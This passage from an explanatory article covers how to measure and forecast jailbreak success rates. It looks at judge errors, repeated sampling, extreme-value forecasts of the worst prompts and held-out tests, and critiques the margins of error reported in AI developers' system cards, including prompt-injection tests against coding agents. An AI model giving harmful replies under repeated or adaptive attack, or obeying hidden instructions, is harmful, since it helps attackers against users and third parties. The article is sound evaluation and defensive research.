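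Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used *importance sampling*. They sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the AI model, then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original version divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but the method requires access to the AI model's weights.

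### How repetition magnifies judging errors

If a request counts as broken once any reply is judged harmful, every extra attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then after 10,000 replies to each request, 63% of requests would be counted as broken even if the AI model had never given a harmful reply. The 74% figure for Llama-3.1-8B therefore depends on the judge raising very few false alarms, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judging errors could affect their estimates.

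Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests 100 times each to Llama 2 and found that the measured success rate depended heavily on how replies were judged. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% using a search for refusal phrases, 80% using a trained classifier and 50% using an AI judge. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some of the replies without a refusal phrase were incoherent.

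Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) used the opposite rule in a study of randomness in jailbreak results. They counted an attack as successful only if all ten of the judge's verdicts were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came entirely from randomness in the judge.

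They conclude that single verdicts overstate success. But requiring ten harmful verdicts can understate it. A judge that recognises a truly harmful reply 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Averaging the ten verdicts would reduce the randomness without making the rule stricter. Some of their comparisons also used only ten prompts, so one changed result moved the success rate by 10 points.

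### Results across an attack's settings

Many attacks have adjustable settings, and attackers can try several. Maple and colleagues argue that researchers should report *distributional attack success*, the results across all the settings they tested, not just one chosen setting. They ran 36 settings of one attack on 100 harmful requests to Mistral-7B. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average setting on 16%, but each request had at least one setting that succeeded.

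The 81% would mislead someone who wanted to know how well the attack typically works or how many requests are vulnerable. The combined figure of 100% could also mislead, because trying 36 settings means making 36 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success on every request, the attack would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.84^36 = 99.8% of requests. Researchers could compare the combined figure with the result of 36 attempts at the best setting to find out how much the variety of settings adds.

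### Forecasting from the most successful prompts

A bell curve fitted to all the prompts takes its shape mostly from ordinary ones. Extreme-value methods use only the most successful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability p that each of 100 to 1,000 prompts would produce a given behaviour, and converted it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

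Extreme-value theory shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, for which

ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

when ψ is large. They fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor.

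For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts succeed at least 0.1% of the time and the top 0.1% succeed at least 1% of the time. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives 3.1 and then 2.0, so the top 0.01% of prompts should succeed at least 4.6% of the time, and the top 0.001% at least 13%.

The main test covered harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. Jones and colleagues compared the method with a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The table gives their average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale to factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

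| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the worst prompt | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen success rate | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one success across all prompts | 19 | 330 |

The bell curve underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. This supports the objection about averages and extremes, but Jones and colleagues fitted their bell curve to ψ rather than the logit, so a regression on logits could do better or worse.

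Even the better method's forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value only 72% of the time. The method relies on only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can change the result. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is much lower than the probability that the model gives any harmful answer.

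A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated replies and checked for a key term anywhere in the answer. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether its success rate would exceed 50%.

The forecasts for the worst prompt covered 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, at most 900 times the size of the initial sample. Jones and colleagues suggest extending the line to billions of prompts, but forecasts on that scale are hard to check.

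### When the new prompts come from a different population

Jones and colleagues drew the initial and later prompts from the same source and didn't test what happens when the source changes or attackers adapt. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that the probability of a rare failure is defined only for a stated distribution of prompts. An automated search can find where an AI model fails but can't measure how often it fails, because the search changes which prompts appear.

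Their method keeps track of the probability by working in stages. It finds the worst tenth of randomly generated prompts, explores similar ones to find the worst tenth of those, and repeats the process. After three stages, it has reached prompts with a combined probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Eshra and colleagues tested the method on very long and repetitive replies, which are costly but not harmful in the sense used here. The estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates for real use.

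A new language is one such change. In the bilingual study, moving from English to Spanish lowered the success rate against Pixtral Large but raised it against Qwen Omni. English data alone could not have predicted either effect, and Van Doren and Ford's prompts were all in US English. The judge may also become less reliable in a new language. For attacks using languages with little digital text, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 96.0% when they searched the replies for refusal phrases and 2.7% when they used an AI judge. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English.

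A new attack method can raise or lower the success rates of all its prompts together. Suppose methods vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logit scale, about the same as the five invented templates in an earlier example. For a new method against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of prompts that usually succeed could then be from 0.5% to 13%, compared with 3% for the average method. As in that example, more prompts from the old methods would not narrow the range.

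Attackers who adapt are even harder to forecast, because they choose each prompt after seeing how the last one did. An attacker who can write prompts like those in the study could also try them at random. So if the forecast for the worst of 1,000 prompts is otherwise correct, it is closer to a minimum for what a persistent attacker can find in 1,000 attempts.

### What held-out tests can check

The most direct way to check a forecast is to set some data aside, fit the regression to the rest and compare its predictions with the held-out results. What the test can establish depends on which data the analyst sets aside.

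| Held out | What the test checks | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Individual prompts | New prompts from the same authors and attack methods | New authors and methods |
| All prompts by some authors | Attackers with other habits and skills | Methods that no author used |
| All prompts from one attack family | A new kind of attack | Attacks designed around later defences |
| All prompts in one language | A new language | Other languages, and judges who behave differently in them |

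When analysts hold out prompts to test a forecast, they have to keep related prompts together. Van Doren and Ford's prompts come in pairs, so a random split would leave many held-out prompts with a closely related prompt in the fitting data, and the forecast would look more accurate than it is.

Angell and colleagues wrote 25 neutral rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and estimated how often each version drew a harmful reply. For one request to the AI model Phi-4, the rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most successful rewording. They then used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the highest success rate among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But with 25 versions of each request, practically every request appeared in both parts, so the test doesn't show whether the method can predict results for new requests as well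 as for new wordings of familiar ones.

Holding out all of an author's prompts, or a whole attack family, is a stronger test but gives fewer results. Van Doren and Ford had 26 prompt authors and six named strategies, so a test on strategies can produce only six comparisons. If the method predicts one strategy badly, that could be chance or a sign that it can't handle new strategies.

Analysts should also check the tail separately from the average. If 3% of prompts usually succeed, a held-out set of 363 should contain about 11 of them, and a count from 5 to 18 would be consistent with the forecast. Counting them requires several replies per prompt. The worst prompt is even harder to check, since each held-out set has only one. Jones and colleagues therefore divided their prompts into many separate sets and made a forecast for each.

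### Why pooling can understate a known danger

Partial pooling can lower the estimate for a dangerous prompt that has had few attempts. Suppose a prompt has worked in all three attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the bell curve above, its most probable success rate is only 63%, because very strong prompts are rare. After ten successes in ten attempts, it is 86%.

These estimates are reasonable if the red team knows nothing else about the prompt. Often the team knows more, for instance that an expert developed the prompt over several days or that it already works on a closely related AI model. The prompt is then no longer exchangeable with the others, and pulling its estimate towards their average understates the danger. The team should either include that information in the regression as a predictor or estimate the prompt's success rate separately, using fresh replies because the attempts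 that first drew attention to the prompt tend to be lucky.

Pooled estimates also vary less than the true success rates. In the earlier formula, a prompt's own result gets a weight of λ, and the standard deviation of the pooled estimates is √λ times that of the true rates. With one attempt per prompt, λ was 0.61, so the pooled estimates had only 78% of the true spread. Counting the estimates above 50% can therefore underestimate the share of dangerous prompts. It is better to calculate that share from the whole fitted distribution, or to draw many plausible sets of success rates from a Bayesian posterior and count the dangerous prompts in each.

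## What laboratory safety reports state and what they leave out

Forecasts like these depend on details such as the number of prompts and the number of replies to each. For commercial AI models, outsiders can usually get those details only from the developer. Developers publish many of their safety results in *system cards*, long reports that accompany a new AI model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a good one to examine because it covers many kinds of red-teaming and often includes counts or margins of error. (Fable and Mythos are the same AI model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors in November, and these have their own card.)

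### Five results from one system card

| Test | Prompts or scenarios | Replies or attempts for each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in a single message | Not given | Not given | Yes |
| Harmful election requests | 300 | Not given | Yes |
| Malicious coding requests | 61 | 10 | No |
| Malicious tasks on a computer | 112 | Not given | No |
| Hidden instructions in coding tasks | 40 | 200 | No |

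For the first test, Anthropic states that the prompts cover 16 policy areas and seven languages, and refers readers to its Claude Opus 5 *System Card* (2026) for the method. None of the five results comes with an estimate of the variance between prompts or an error rate for the grader.

The card also has some good features. Anthropic reports many results both with and without the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that its consumer product gives the AI model. Under several tables, it notes that the highlighting of the best scores ignores margins of error. It also explains that scores for older AI models differ from those in earlier cards because the tests have changed, so a reader should compare AI models within one card. Anthropic has published its whole evaluation of political even-handedness, whose 1,350 pairs of prompts are harmless.

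### Working out what a margin means

Anthropic doesn't explain its margins of error beside these results, but readers can work out how some were calculated. Mythos 5.1 gave harmless replies to all but one of the 300 harmful election requests, or 99.67%, with a margin of ±0.66 points. The ordinary formula for 300 independent prompts gives 1.96 × √(0.0033 × 0.9967/300) = 0.65 points. Dividing by 299, as is usual when estimating a variance from a sample, and using the slightly larger multiplier from the t distribution gives 0.66. The reported figure is therefore almost certainly a 95% margin based on one reply per prompt, so it can support a claim about similar prompts.

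The Wilson interval is more suitable for scores this close to 100%, and it puts the failure rate between 0.06% and 1.9%. Several other AI models had no failures, and Anthropic gives their scores as 100% with no margin, although a model with a true failure rate of 1% would still produce 300 harmless replies in a row about 5% of the time. OpenAI addressed a similar problem six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it expanded the alignment section to explain that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in all settings.

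The main harmful-request test is harder to interpret. If Anthropic used the same formula there, rearranging it gives the number of independent replies that each margin implies:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/margin²

| AI model | Harmless replies | Margin | Implied number of independent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | ±0.73 | 3,600 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | ±0.16 | 53,000 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | ±0.15 | 55,000 |
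| Fable 5 | 96.94% | ±0.21 | 26,000 |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | ±0.20 | 27,000 |

The reported margins imply about twice as many replies for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 as for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, probably because Anthropic combines results with and without "thinking" (reasoning before the answer) for AI models that offer both settings. The doubling suggests that the formula treats replies to the same prompt as independent, which would make the margins too narrow for claims about similar prompts.

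Fable 5.1 doesn't fit the pattern, because 26,000 replies would give a margin of ±0.27 instead of ±0.73. It doesn't seem to have been tested on fewer replies in every area, since the implied numbers for requests about disordered eating are 1,700 for Fable 5.1 and 1,800 for Fable 5. Anthropic may have used a different formula for the overall figure, such as one that groups translations of the same request. Dividing 26,000 by the seven languages gives 3,700, but this could be a coincidence. The figure could also be a misprint.

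Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5. Detecting a gap of this size as significant without pairing the prompts takes about 1,200 independent prompts for each AI model. The test probably has that many, but readers can't check because some prompts could be translations or minor variations of others.

According to Anthropic, most of the gap between the overall harmless rates of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from requests about illegal substances. If all 16 policy areas have the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1's harmless rate in that area must be more than 13 points below Opus 5's. That is a much larger difference than the overall rates suggest, and someone building a service for drug users would want to know it. Anthropic attributes the difference to Fable 5.1's tendency to refuse the explicit request and then give practical details while trying to reduce harm.

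Grouping matters even more in tests that use whole conversations. For influence operations, such as running networks of fake accounts, Anthropic wrote 16 scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. Suppose an AI model behaves appropriately in 90% of the 160 conversations. The margin is ±4.6 points if the conversations are treated as independent, but ±10.9 points if those from the same scenario have an intraclass correlation of 0.5. For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reports appropriate behaviour in 60% of conversations for Mythos 5.1 and 54% for Mythos 5, each with a margin of ±14 points, and reasonably describes the two as comparable.

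### One refusal rate, two kinds of weakness

Anthropic reports no margin of error for the malicious coding test. It ran 61 prompts asking for things like malware and hidden monitoring software, ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, so it failed to refuse in about 59 of 610 runs. Readers can calculate a margin from these figures if they assume a value for the intraclass correlation ρ between runs of the same prompt, which Anthropic does not report.

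| Assumed ρ | Margin for these 61 prompts | Margin for similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2.3 points | ±2.3 points |
| 0.3 | ±2.0 points | ±4.5 points |
| 0.6 | ±1.5 points | ±5.9 points |
| 0.9 | ±0.7 points | ±7.1 points |

Two very different AI models could both score 90.3%. In one, six prompts nearly always work and the other 55 never do. An attacker with one of those six would succeed at once, but Anthropic could study them and train the AI model to refuse them. In the other, every prompt works about one time in ten. No small set of prompts stands out for Anthropic to study, and an attacker who sent any one prompt 50 times would almost certainly succeed. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, so it has the data to tell which description is closer, but a reader of the card can't.

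The 6.7-point gap with Opus 5, which refused 83.6% of the time, is uncertain for the same reason. If all 610 runs for each AI model were independent, the gap's margin would be ±3.8 and the difference would be clear. With ρ = 0.6, whether the gap is significant depends on how much the two AI models fail on the same prompts. If their success rates on individual prompts have a correlation of 0.8, the margin for similar prompts is ±4.9, and Mythos 5.1 is still significantly better. If the correlation is 0.5, the margin is ±7.0 and the gap could be due to the choice of prompts. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the standard error of the paired difference, which its researcher Miller recommends for such comparisons.

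The test of malicious computer use has 112 tasks, and Mythos 5.1 refused 96 of them (85.71%). If there was one run per task, the Wilson interval for its failure rate is 9% to 22%. Sonnet 5's refusal rate of 84.68% doesn't match any whole number of refusals out of 112, or out of 224 if there were two runs per task. It does match 94 out of 111, so some results may be missing.

### Results per attempt and per scenario

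Anthropic reports success rates for hidden instructions in coding tasks both per attempt and per scenario. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against the new models. Without extra defences, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success.

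If every scenario had the same 9.26% success rate, practically all 40 would have fallen within 200 attempts. Nine survived, so the scenarios must differ a lot. An analyst can estimate how much by assuming, as Feng and colleagues did for repeated attempts, that the success rates follow a beta distribution. This distribution has two parameters, α and β, and Anthropic's figures supply two conditions:

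- the average success rate, α/(α + β), is 0.0926
- the share of scenarios that survive 200 attempts is 9/40

Solving these gives α ≈ 0.36 and β ≈ 3.5. The intraclass correlation is 1/(α + β + 1), or about 0.2. Treating all 8,000 attempts as independent would give a margin of ±0.6 points, but the margin for generalizing to similar scenarios is about ±4.1 points. The fitted curve predicts that about 40% of scenarios would have at least one successful attempt in the first ten.

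This calculation shows how much readers can learn from one extra column in a table, but it relies on a beta distribution fitted to only two figures. It also applies only to an attacker that has trained on the scenarios it attacks. Anthropic rightly calls this assumption permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on their exact target.

Some of the differences in the same table are probably due to chance. The extra defences are unlikely to have helped the attacker, but for Sonnet 5 without thinking, 0.15% of attempts succeeded with them off and 0.20% with them on, or about 12 and 16 successes in 8,000 attempts.

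Gray Swan also ran a benchmark of 1,804 hidden-instruction attacks taken from public competitions. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on many AI models, so the results describe proven attacks instead of typical ones. Anthropic left out AI models that had been targets in those competitions because competitors often tailor attacks to their targets. Excluding them avoids one form of the selection bias that arises when red teams reuse attacks that worked on an earlier model.

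In some of these tests, a safety filter passed the request to an older AI model, Opus 4.8. The card reports one successful attack in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and four in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. Anthropic concludes that the switch doesn't reduce robustness on this benchmark. Readers can check this conclusion because Anthropic published the counts. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% intervals for the success rate would be 0.002% to 0.34% for Opus 4.8 and 0.02% to 0.19% for Fable 5.1. Both rates are low, but the data are too sparse to rule out one being several times the other.

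### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. In their view, two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and both measurements are valid. A narrow margin of error doesn't ensure that either condition is met.

Even within one card, the quantity changes with the set-up. The next table gives the share of replies to harmful requests that Anthropic judged harmful:

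| AI model | Without a system prompt | With the consumer system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 is less safe than Opus 5, but with the system prompt its failure rate is about a third of Opus 5's. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first is relevant to developers who build on the bare model and the second to people who use Anthropic's app.

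Failure rates are harder to compare between companies, because both the test settings and the prompts differ. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most people use that setting. Anthropic tests Fable 5.1 only with thinking on, since users can't turn it off. Both choices are sensible, but the resulting rates apply to different conditions. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests taken from real use and from human red-teaming. A set chosen for difficulty can show whether a new AI model has improved, but the failure rate on it will be higher than in ordinary use, and another company's set may be easier or harder. Ranking Astra against Fable 5.1 would require testing both on the same prompts with the same grader.

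The second condition, valid measurement, can fail even when two AI models share a grader. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative, and says the grader flagged many replies for containing practical details even though they also discouraged drug use. Fable 5.1 tended to give such replies, so a strict grader may have penalized it more heavily than it penalized Opus 5.

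Suppose the grader catches every harmful reply but also flags 3% of Fable 5.1's harmless replies and 1% of Opus 5's. The true harmful rate is then (m − f)/(1 − f), where m is the measured harmful rate and f is the false-alarm rate. This gives 2.4% for Fable 5.1 and 2.7% for Opus 5, which reverses their order. These false-alarm rates are invented, and Anthropic may reasonably count practical details as harmful. But readers need the grader's error rates for each AI model, because a single overall accuracy figure wouldn't show whether they differ between models.

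### Reasons for publishing less

Developers have strong reasons to keep the text of their prompts secret, but those reasons don't apply to the number of prompts. A list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Published prompts also tend to end up in training data, after which an AI model can refuse those exact prompts without being any safer. Anthropic similarly says that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist them and still be vulnerable to new ones.

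Another reason is that large effects are clear without precise intervals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a gap of 32.5 points, the ordinary formula gives a significant result with about a dozen independent prompts. That formula is unreliable for such small samples, but a few dozen prompts would be plenty. A detailed variance analysis would hardly change the conclusion that Astra refused far more of these requests.

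The selection of prompts matters more than the sampling error here. If OpenAI had included some jailbreaks because they had worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison would favour Astra. The argument about large effects also doesn't apply to small gaps, such as the 1.67 points between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

Developers also have little time between releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) appeared on June 26, and the card for GPT-6 Astra followed 69 days later, on September 3. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 also came 69 days after the card for Fable 5.1. A developer can't repeat every test with a new panel of human raters in ten weeks, but it can compute a clustered standard error from the scores it already has in minutes.

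Checking a grader takes longer. In the example with false-alarm rates of 3% and 1%, people would need to check about 500 harmless replies from each of the two AI models to detect the difference. At three minutes per reply, that is 50 hours of work, which several reviewers could finish in a few days.

### What developers could disclose safely

Most of the missing information is numerical and doesn't require publishing any prompts.

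| Disclosure | What a reader could do with it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of prompts, templates and replies per prompt | Judge the effective sample size | Very little |
| How many prompts succeeded in 0, 1, 2, … of their attempts | Calculate both margins and the share of prompts that usually work | Very little |
| Standard error of the paired difference | Tell whether one AI model is better on similar prompts | Very little |
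| Failure rates by harm category | See whether one category drives the result | Shows attackers where to concentrate |
| Grader's error rates for each AI model | Correct the comparison for bias | May reveal gaps if the same grader also blocks harmful replies in use |
| Item-level scores with the text removed | Fit a mixed-effects regression | Someone who knows some of the prompts might recognise them |

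The second row would be especially useful for the malicious coding test. Anthropic would need to publish only 11 numbers, which would give how many of the 61 prompts the model failed to refuse in exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 of the ten runs. Readers could then distinguish six very dangerous prompts from a weakness spread across all 61. Publishing the estimated variance components, or just ρ, would take even less space but would not show whether the prompts fall into two clumps.

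Publishing item-level scores would allow the widest range of checks. Each row could contain the score, the language, the AI model, the grader, a random code for the prompt, and codes for the prompt's template and original request. The template and request codes are essential, because without them 20 rewordings of one request would look like 20 independent prompts. If the prompt codes stayed the same across releases, readers could compare AI models prompt by prompt. For the most dangerous categories, such as biological weapons, a developer could publish only the overall figures and let outside evaluators see the item-level data in confidence.

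This would also make outside reviews more informative. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the reports were but did not test the models. With masked scores, reviewers could recalculate the margins instead of only noting whether a card includes them.

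Developers could also state whether each margin of error applies to performance on the tested items or on similar items, a distinction NIST makes. For the malicious coding test with ρ = 0.6, the entry could be "90.3% refused (±1.5 for these 61 prompts, ±5.9 for similar prompts)".
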